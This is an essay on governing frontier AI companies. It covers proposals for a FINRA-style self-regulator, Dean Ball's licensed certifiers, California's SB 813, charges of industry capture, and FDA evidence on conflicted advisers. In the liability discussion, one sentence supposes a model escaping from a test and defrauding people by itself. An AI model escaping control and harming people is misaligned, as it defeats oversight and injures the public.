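*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, while Sam Altman and Elon Musk each called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who generally opposes regulating technology, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. About a month earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested a plan with a larger role for government. According to SiliconANGLE, he suggested copying the way the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation.

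The executives had a reason to want a regulator even if they expected it to be fairly strict. In June, officials had used export controls against Anthropic and pressed OpenAI to limit a release. A body with published tests and a 30-day deadline would be more predictable than such interventions.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argued in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The law professor Stavros Gadinis worried more about political control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026),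 he preferred independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls.

### What the administration has done with the idea

The administration considered a similar plan that summer. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street firms would help AI companies set the safety standards.

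Giving banks a role would be a useful check on cybersecurity testing. They buy AI models and are obvious targets for hackers who use AI, so they would want the tests to be demanding. They have less reason to press for tests of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

By August, officials had circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The White House and major AI developers reached an accord in September, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took to mean that the country would continue to let the companies regulate themselves.

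The accord did not rule out a joint body, and it encourages the companies to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, thought many people had overlooked that line. He predicted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, would implicitly approve the six companies' setting up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows the model well because he oversaw FINRA as chairman of the SEC.

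By early December 2026 the White House had set dates for the companies to hire auditors but had not announced a self-regulatory organisation. Trump would not need new legislation to encourage the companies to form one. But the SEC's power over self-regulators concerns securities markets, so Congress would probably have to act before a similar body could block a model's release or make an AI developer join.

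### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies already have their own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum's members share information about threats and safety practices, and it has helped fund outside research.

The Forum has no public mandate. Its members fund and govern it, no law requires a developer to join, and no federal agency can overrule it. It also cannot stop a member from releasing a model. This arrangement is fine for a group that mainly exchanges technical information, and companies may speak more freely about their failures when no regulator is present. But the Forum would be a poor substitute for FINRA, because if it wrote the standards that the accord calls for, the companies would be setting their own rules without any public governors.

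### Ball's licensed certifiers

The policy analyst Dean Ball set out the main alternative. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argued that a single regulator would adapt too slowly and that lawsuits would leave AI standards to judges and juries with no particular expertise. His plan has five main steps:

1. Congress or a state legislature creates a commission to license private certifiers. Some members hold their seats because of their government jobs, such as the director of the standards agency NIST, while the President and Congress appoint others, ideally from outside government.
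2. The commission licenses certifiers that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry. It judges whether they can do the work but has no broad power to make rules.
3. A developer that wants certification picks a certifier, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
4. A certified developer gets a safe harbour from tort liability, meaning that people harmed by someone else's misuse of its model cannot sue it for damages.
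5. A certifier can withdraw a developer's protection for failing to comply. The commission can revoke the certifier's own licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations.

If a criminal used a certified model to commit fraud, the safe harbour would prevent the victims from suing the developer. Victims could still sue if the model escaped from a test and defrauded people by itself, or if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball suggests that a legislature could restrict the protection to smaller incidents, for example those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

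He wants several certifiers because competition should keep costs down and encourage new methods, including using AI to monitor AI. One certifier might specialise in open models and another in robotics. The idea draws heavily on a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies that would be covered.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier, though he wrote that the views in the paper were his own. Fathom was also sponsoring a similar plan in California.

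### What became of SB 813

State senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813 originally had California's attorney general license private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that only a handful of organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

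The attorney general could revoke a designation on any of five grounds:

- the organisation's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it systematically failed to follow the plan
- it lost its independence from the AI industry
- new technology made its methods obsolete
- a model or application it had certified caused significant harm

The liability protection was much broader than Ball's. It covered personal injury and property damage from a certified product unless the defendant's misconduct was intentional, and it protected businesses using the product as well as its developer. The committee's analysis gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system but deploys it anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable.

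Consumer lawyers and child-safety advocates opposed SB 813's legal immunity for certified developers. The technology trade group TechNet also opposed the bill, partly because it thought industry would have too little influence over the certifiers. McNerney agreed to replace immunity with a rebuttable presumption, so that a court would assume a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The judiciary committee approved the bill 10–0, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

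By January 2026, legislators had rewritten the bill to replace the attorney general with a new state AI commission, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A later version required the commission to write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The software trade group BSA still objected in August that California risked diverging from international standards.

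Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, along with another that creates a state registry of AI auditors (CIO Dive). The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains neither the commission nor the presumption. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending or removing them. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

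California therefore created a way to approve auditors but not to license developers, and no developer has to hire an approved auditor. In a lawsuit, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer can use it as evidence but still lose. The other benefit is reputation, which may matter to a hospital or bank choosing between models. The six companies in the accord are due to hire their first auditors a year before California's deadline for its criteria.

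### Who sits, who pays and who can overrule

The table compares FINRA with the three plans. Only FINRA has a fixed formula for its board.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body | Ball's certifiers | California's verification organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Public governors must outnumber industry governors | Must include independent experts and open-source representatives, with no set majority | Left to each certifier, subject to independence from industry | Left to each organisation, subject to the state's independence criteria |
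| Who pays | Member firms | Mostly industry | Presumably the developers that seek certification | The companies they assess may pay, at market rates |
| Who can overrule it | The SEC, then the courts | A federal overseer with unspecified powers | The commission, by revoking the licence | The state agency, by suspending or ending the designation |
| What the public sees | Rules and disciplinary decisions, but not examinations or board meetings | No rule on publishing test results | Published standards, but no duty to publish audits | The state's criteria, but no duty to publish audits |

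If the six signatories formed a body using FINRA's formula and each took a seat, the body would need at least seven public governors. That is a firmer guarantee of balance than the Federal Advisory Committee Act's "fairly balanced" requirement.

Filling the seven seats would be hard because the people best qualified for them often have the same ties to the companies as safety auditors, and FINRA's one-year gap would disqualify few of them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest gradually pull a board away from public priorities. A longer gap and a ban on holding AI shares would help but would also leave fewer eligible experts.

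### Would an industry-funded body go easy on its funders?

FINRA's record gives critics some support. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Kahn also describes a study by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it.

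SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers. FINRA's rule also lets a firm contest the label or dismiss staff to avoid it, which might explain part of the gap. Even so, a count of zero suggests that FINRA is not eager to confront its members.

An AI body would be more exposed to this pressure than FINRA is. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and they can't stop paying without giving up their business. If six AI companies split the cost of a voluntary body equally, any one could take away a sixth of the body's budget by leaving. The pressure would be greatest during the voluntary period that Hassabis proposes, when the body would also be designing the tests that later become mandatory.

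He would address this by putting independent experts on the board and giving the federal government oversight of the body. He also wants the body to develop its own secret tests, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. Secret tests would make cheating harder, but they wouldn't affect how strictly the body responds when a paying member fails.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but only "neutral, non-industry money" could fund the work of defining what counts as safe. Congress is the obvious source, but it gives very little even to the government's own model-testing centre. Private donors could help, but some have conflicts of interest too. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic.

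In October, Nguyen added that the members should include companies that use AI in finance and health care, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the organisation rejected their advice, they could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer. Other companies could still outvote them, but outsiders would be able to see what the disagreement was about.

### Would competing certifiers become lenient?

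Certifiers that compete for clients can attract them by setting weaker standards. Credit rating agencies are the usual cautionary example. The companies issuing securities paid for the ratings, and public trust in the agencies collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised the same concern in its analysis of SB 813 and doubted that the attorney general could monitor the certifiers continuously.

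Ball's answer is a shared penalty. If companies A and B both choose the most lenient certifier and B's model causes a major harm, the commission can revoke the certifier's licence, and A loses its legal protection along with B. This should lead each company to avoid certifiers with a reputation for being lax. To keep certifiers independent, he also suggests requiring staff to sell their AI investments, barring people who recently worked in the industry from the boards, and capping their share of the staff.

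The shared penalty might work on a small certifier with a few careless clients, but it is less convincing if most of the industry uses the same certifier. The commission would then have to strip every leading developer of its protection because of one company's failure, and it might well decide not to. A developer that understood this would look for the most popular certifier, which could easily be the most lenient.

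Another weakness is that the commission would often learn that a certifier was lax only after an accident. The defence in the original SB 813 depended on whether the product was certified at the time of the injury, so a developer could keep it against people hurt before the certification ended.

A commission could remove the incentive by assigning each developer a certifier, perhaps at random. Certifiers would then have no need to win clients, but this would also eliminate much of the competition that Ball hopes will lower costs and improve methods.

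The California law that Newsom signed takes a more modest approach. It bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result, and it requires the agency to consider conflicts of interest when deciding whether to suspend an auditor. A developer can still hire a friendlier auditor the next year, but it gains less by doing so than it would have under the original bill, because a court can examine how thorough the audit was and give it little weight. The original bill's legal shield was meant to persuade developers to accept oversight, but it would also have given them their strongest reason to look for a lenient certifier.

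## What critics mean by industry capture, and the replies

A certifier that goes easy on its clients is one kind of captured overseer, but critics of the AI industry usually have something larger in mind. They make three separate charges:

- Large developers use safety rules to shut out smaller and open-source rivals.
- Companies use advisory seats and voluntary pledges to keep binding rules away.
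- Companies set the terms of debate, so that researchers and officials study some harms and neglect others.

Critics who allege industry capture may mean that large companies use safety law to crush start-ups, or that they use pledges to avoid such law. These charges are easy to confuse because in both the industry gets what it wants, but they require different evidence and different remedies. The remedy may be less safety law in the first case and is probably more in the second.

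### Shutting out smaller rivals

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

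Sacks returned to the subject in August 2026. He argued that any new AI agency would resemble the state offices that issue driving licences, and that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers pressed ahead (Kahn, 2026).

The mechanism is a compliance cost that is the same for small and large companies. Suppose that testing a model for dangerous abilities and documenting the results costs $5 million. That would be less than a hundredth of one percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, which was running at $65 billion by August 2026, but it might be a start-up's whole budget. A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its models would look neutral but ban only open ones.

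George Stigler's theory fits this charge well. He listed four favours an industry may seek from the state: subsidies, control over new entrants, power over substitute products and help fixing prices. A licensing rule for AI models could give large developers control over entrants, and restrictions on open models would weaken a cheap substitute.

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist now on Trump's science council, made a similar argument in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition. Andreessen's bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a protected cartel of AI vendors. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also casts AI safety advocates as the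 Baptists. Because sincere campaigners can win a law that mostly benefits someone else, this argument doesn't require anyone to be lying about the risks, which makes it stronger than Sacks's.

People who favour regulation can also worry about capture. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, accepts that the public wants AI safety rules but argues that the field has "enormous potential" for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to "unjustly enrich themselves". Under this definition the enrichment must be unjust, so a rule that raises small companies' costs is not necessarily capture and may still be worth having.

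Anthropic's record on California's SB 53 is evidence against the charge in its case. A company seeking to capture regulation would be expected to back rules with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small firms. The 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, so it was supporting a requirement that would apply to it but not to most start-ups.

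KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Amodei did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so. A sceptic could conclude that the exemption for small companies was partly public relations, but those companies benefit from it whatever the motive.

The exemption doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't help a large company that releases open models, and a later legislature could lower the threshold. Anthropic also favours tight limits on selling American chips to China, whose developers make many of the leading open models. Amodei defends the limits on security grounds, but they would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

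In August 2026, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and favour smaller ones, and that he wanted rules with room for open models. He also argued that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing power needed to train and run it. This is probably the strongest counterargument, because a company that must spend billions of dollars on chips to compete at the frontier will hardly notice the cost of a safety report. But it doesn't apply to a small developer that adapts someone else's open model, so the details of an exemption still matter.

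Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food-safety rules that large chains find easier to follow. That comparison is less helpful, since opening a restaurant is cheap and few companies can build a frontier model. Kahn also points out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that countries that drop safeguards to win an AI race endanger one another.

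Events in 2026 also count against the idea that Anthropic had captured federal policy. Officials forced it to withdraw models and reportedly left open models out of their testing framework. These decisions are weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted, but they gave it little of the protection it was supposedly seeking.

Sacks and Andreessen also have AI investments that could gain from lighter rules. Exemptions can be as valuable to some companies as barriers are to others. Yew and Judge (2025) report in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that Google asked the European Union to exclude open-source software from its AI Act, and the final law included an exemption with some exceptions. An alliance whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle sought similar treatment in SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

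### Keeping binding rules away

The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the concentration of power in technology, worries that companies will face too few rules. In 2025 it was part of a coalition of labour, consumer and other groups that launched a "People's AI Action Plan". *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes the coalition's complaint that the White House's own plan "is written by Big Tech interests". AI Now had warned in 2023 that relying mainly on audits to deal with harmful AI could entrench the companies' power, and the September 2026 accord relies heavily on audits.

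Yew and Judge give a detailed account of how safety work can keep binding rules away. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's idea that companies can reduce the cost of law either by avoiding it or by changing it. Their account of safety testing has roughly four steps:

1. Companies promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. They present the tests as rigorous enough to rely on.
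2. When officials consider regulation, companies describe the science of testing as "nascent". OpenAI did so in 2023. Amodei did so in 2024, as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
3. Companies, governments and universities invest in better tests. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help to pay for the AI Safety Fund, which awards research grants.
4. The research makes the tests more credible, so the voluntary promises look sufficient.

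Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to stop a larger one. They argue that tests can help companies avoid regulation even when the tests are useful. A government testing centre can strengthen this effect if it lends its name to tests but publishes little about them.

The companies' two claims about testing can both be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's next decision and still too crude to write into a statute. Amodei told KQED that the precise tests in SB 1047 would have been too rigid and soon out of date. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53, which left companies more freedom over testing, and that is some evidence that he was sincere.

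If pledges forestall regulation, companies would probably make them when binding rules look likely, and officials would cite them as a reason to wait. Some of this has happened. Mayorkas suggested that wide adoption of his board's framework might delay regulation, and on the day the six companies signed the accord, Trump promised not to limit AI development.

But pledges have also led to law. The companies' 2023 promises to the White House came a few months before Biden's order made some safety reporting compulsory. SB 53 turned a voluntary practice into a duty with financial penalties. Anthropic supported it partly because it would "formalize practices" that leading developers already followed. A critic can fairly reply that such a law is easy to support. Even so, a company that dropped the practice when it became inconvenient would now break the law.

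Defenders can also argue that the pledges may not have replaced any law, since Congress has passed little AI safety legislation. To show that a pledge prevented a law, a critic would need to identify a bill with a good chance of passing and legislators who lost interest in it because of the pledge. Trump's opposition to regulation is a simpler explanation for much of what happened in 2025 and 2026.

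Stigler's theory is less useful for explaining why companies oppose regulation because he was mainly explaining why industries seek it. He treated burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. A company is unlikely to support a rule to shut out rivals and also oppose it to protect itself, so a critic has to decide which motive applies in each case. Different companies may have different motives, and one company may back a mild rule to prevent a harsher one.

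Birhane and colleagues define capture broadly enough to cover all of this. They sorted it into 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hype and retaliation against whistleblowers, and identified 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification for capture in the articles was that regulation stifles innovation.

There are several reasons to treat their total with caution. Two researchers labelled each article separately and initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, then resolved their differences through discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. The list of mechanisms also includes governments adopting the industry's framing, which they might have done because a good argument persuaded them. The researchers describe their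 work as interpretive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

### Choosing which harms get studied

Research on advanced AI is expensive, so academics often depend on companies for models, computing power or money, and some also hold company jobs. As a result, fewer researchers may choose certain topics, even if no one forbids them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) draws a parallel with the soda industry, which funds distracting stories about sugar and health. It also argues that lenient disclosure rules let technology companies steer academic research. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named agenda-setting more often than any other channel of influence.

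The press may reinforce the effect. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which none of the 25 most-quoted people or organisations came from civil society.

If companies' interests shape research, harms from heavy use of a product should get less attention than harms that put customers off. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) found a pattern like this in *Brainrot*, after searching the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten concerned harms to users' thinking or mental health. Two of those ten were about addiction, and none were about deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising because AI does the work.

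Industry's hold on academic research is only one of five explanations that Chalkidis and Søgaard offer. Existing law pushes companies to deal with discrimination and illegal content. Customers want products they can trust and feel comfortable using. Researchers can spot a toxic sentence more easily than a gradual loss of skill, and they have career reasons to choose problems that promise quick results. The search covered mainly technical conferences, while psychologists and doctors publish much of their work on addiction elsewhere.

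A similar search at FAccT, a conference that welcomes criticism of AI, found broadly similar priorities. That could mean these harms are hard to study, or that the industry influences research outside its own laboratories. Birhane and colleagues point out that large technology companies sponsor FAccT, but they published their own attack on those companies there, so sponsorship hasn't silenced every critic.

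Some critics argue that companies talk about future catastrophes to distract people from present harms. The conference papers give this claim little support. Papers on false information and on discrimination and hate speech outnumbered those on malicious uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The papers do seem to neglect harms that build up slowly, so a complaint limited to those harms would be more plausible.

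Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* that safety researchers focus on misuse and catastrophe and neglect harm to workers. They cite a study that found a 21% fall in online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT's release. They recommend that policymakers consult a wide range of groups to avoid capture.

Evidence from the advisory bodies gives mixed support to the charge of industry capture. The risk report requested from Trump's science council does not have to cover jobs or mental health, but the officials on the task force chose the report's subjects. The National AI Advisory Committee considered displaced workers because Congress had told it to. In both cases, the people who wrote the mandate set much of the agenda before any vendor member could comment.

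Legal pressure can also make a company pay attention to a harm it has neglected. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with reminders to take breaks and new safeguards around self-harm. Kahn notes that the company was then under legal scrutiny over how the chatbot dealt with young people.

### What a vendor's seat adds

The case for vendor members is that they know things the government doesn't, can judge whether advice is practical, and can commit their companies to following it. Officials can get some of each benefit without giving vendors seats.

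| Benefit | How to get it without a seat | What a seat can add |
|---|---|---|
| Information about models, incidents and plans | Testimony, subpoenas and disclosure duties | Answers to questions that officials didn't know to ask |
| Advice that companies can carry out | Written comments and technical meetings on a draft | Time to work through objections with other members |
| Commitments from the companies | A signed agreement or a law | A chance to shape the promise, which may make the company keener to keep it |

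Of the benefits of giving companies a seat on a safety body, information is the one the government can most easily get without doing so. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer written questions, whether or not they want to cooperate. In January 2024 it used this power to question five companies about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and it published a staff report a year later. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies about companion chatbots and their effects on children.

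Forcing companies to provide information has limits, though. A subpoena works best when officials know which document to ask for. Executives prepare carefully for congressional hearings, and their lawyers usually advise them to volunteer little. Disclosure laws make companies report regularly, but legislators have to decide in advance what the reports must cover. A researcher who knows a model well might tell a committee that it is asking about the wrong danger, but an official drafting a subpoena may never hear that.

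The second benefit, practical advice, is a better reason to include vendors. Someone who runs a data centre can explain that a proposed security check would shut it down for a week, but they can do so in a technical meeting or a public comment without voting on the final recommendation. A seat helps most when members have to answer one another, which requires other members who know enough to object. For example, if a company calls a safeguard impossible, an independent specialist can ask why a competitor already uses it.

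Someone with authority over a company must make its commitments, but that person doesn't need an advisory seat. The six signatories of the White House accord made their promises without joining a formal advisory committee. Mayorkas gave chief executives seats on his board, but it closed before anyone had publicly checked whether they followed its framework. A law can also require action from a company that would never volunteer, although it may take much longer to pass.

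### Seats compared with lobbying, elections and jobs

Companies have many other ways to influence policy, including lobbying. Yew and Judge report that the number of companies lobbying on AI more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, according to federal disclosures, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta's total covers subjects besides AI, but it is more than twice the $10 million the government's model-testing centre receives a year.

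Election spending is even larger. Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025, with Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main backers. It is a super PAC, so it can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. By February 2026, Meta was preparing to spend $65 million, mainly on state elections, and Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

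AI companies and investors are therefore funding opposing sides of the debate over regulation, which makes it harder to describe the industry as having a single position. Anthropic's contribution could support Sacks's suspicion that it is trying to buy regulation. But the companies and investors opposing regulation have contributed far more, which fits AI Now's concerns better.

Companies' money does not guarantee them the policies they want. In 2025, several large technology companies supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of the ban thus got part of what they wanted from the President after losing in Congress, and neither effort required a seat on an advisory body.

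A seat still lets a company do something that donations don't, which is to help write a document that carries the government's name, at an early stage when a small change in wording may attract little attention. It also costs very little. But a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act has to announce its meetings and keep minutes, whereas lobbying reports give subjects and total spending but not what a lobbyist told a particular official. Removing vendor members from committees could push some of their influence into less visible channels.

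People also move between government and the companies. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases, six of them American, in their 100 articles. In four of the ten, officials still had a stake in a company while holding public office. These cases come from news coverage, so they are not an estimate of how often such moves happen.

Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, worked for the AI data company Scale AI before returning to government in 2025. Tarun Chhabra went from Biden's National Security Council to Anthropic. Amodei says that every major AI company has hired policy experts from both parties and from recent administrations. Such hiring helps each side understand the other, and government badly needs people who can spot a misleading test result. But it can also make officials reluctant to offend companies that might later hire them, even if nobody has discussed a job.

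A recent Anthropic appointment shows how hard it would be to write a rule that covers every case. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, helped lead the expert group whose 2025 report informed SB 53. Anthropic, which the law covers, later announced that he would become its first chief global affairs officer. A ban on vendor members would not have kept him out of the group, because he was running a think tank at the time. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected the report.

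## Whether members' financial interests change the advice: the evidence

Nobody has directly measured whether vendor members change the advice that AI bodies give. A researcher would need to compare the positions of members who had a financial stake in each recommendation with those of members who didn't. AI bodies leave little record of those positions, because they rarely vote and seldom publish drafts. When members do take public positions, they tend to agree. For example, the Homeland Security board unanimously supported its framework, but we can't tell from that support whether the chief executives had wanted something different from the civil rights leaders.

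The closest evidence on AI comes from interviews and written comments to regulators. Medicine has much better evidence on conflicts of interest, because outside advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) disclose their ties to drug companies and then vote on the record.

### What people in AI policy report

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff and four with people at European or British think tanks. Most of the rest were with academics and people at American think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewer showed interviewees a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

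| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |

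An advisory seat could help with agenda-setting, but the interviewees mostly described it happening through other channels, such as workshops for officials or safety policies that companies publish and regulators then copy. Advisory councils come up only in a footnote. It cites one interviewee for the idea that too many industry seats could enable capture, and gives Mayorkas's board as an example.

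A former congressional staffer described a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials to speak. They gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. A vendor member would probably do much the same, and a committee would struggle to tell the two apart when both come from the same expert.

Most interviewees did not think US AI policy had already been captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which counts slightly against David Sacks's version of the capture charge.

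The counts show how many interviews included a channel as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Wei and colleagues found interviewees through expert lists, searches and referrals, and did not contact anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Employees of those companies might have described some of the same dinners as ordinary consultation.

### What companies put in writing

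Companies might also influence regulators by supplying more technical evidence than anyone else can match or check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared citations across types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

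Companies cited fewer sources than other organisations did. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as companies, civil-society groups 2.3 times and trade associations 1.7 times. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Companies mainly cited websites, while the trade associations that often represent them cited far more law.

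About half of companies' comments cited the company's own work at least once, which was not reliably different from other groups. Just 38 organisations, including 10 companies and 13 civil-society groups, produced 55% of all self-citations. However, 64% of companies' citations to their own research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 39% for universities.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. That seems right, but the low counts could have other explanations. A company describing its own safety tests may have nothing to cite, and a company that can call a cabinet secretary has less need to put its best material in a public comment.

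They also could not test whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the proposals had not led to regulation. They cite Alexander Love, who analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Drug committees that vote on record

The FDA asks committees of outside scientists whether it should approve particular drugs. It doesn't have to follow their advice, but the researcher Joseph Daval found that its decisions agreed with the committee's vote 86% of the time a year later, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* reports that when they differed, the FDA was more likely than its advisers to favour approval.

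*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had earlier threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure.

The voting analysis covered 76 meetings about specific products. Members with a conflict of any kind were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one. This is a relative figure, so if 60% of the others voted yes, about 66% of the conflicted members would. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but would not have reversed any result.

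Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, although approval would presumably hurt that competitor. Members with ties to the drug's maker (the sponsor) showed no clear pattern, but only 11 meetings could be used to test this. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry, in which case the money need not have caused the votes.

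Conflicts of interest can appear to matter much more in individual meetings than they do on average. In 2005, a panel considered the risks of three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the conflicted advisers' votes, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

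The FDA then commissioned a more detailed study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009). It found no statistically significant link between members' financial ties and their votes, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2016).

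Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, had much more data, with 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members over 15 years. She separated members by whom they had ties to:

| Member's financial ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, relative to members with no ties | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 |
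| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 |

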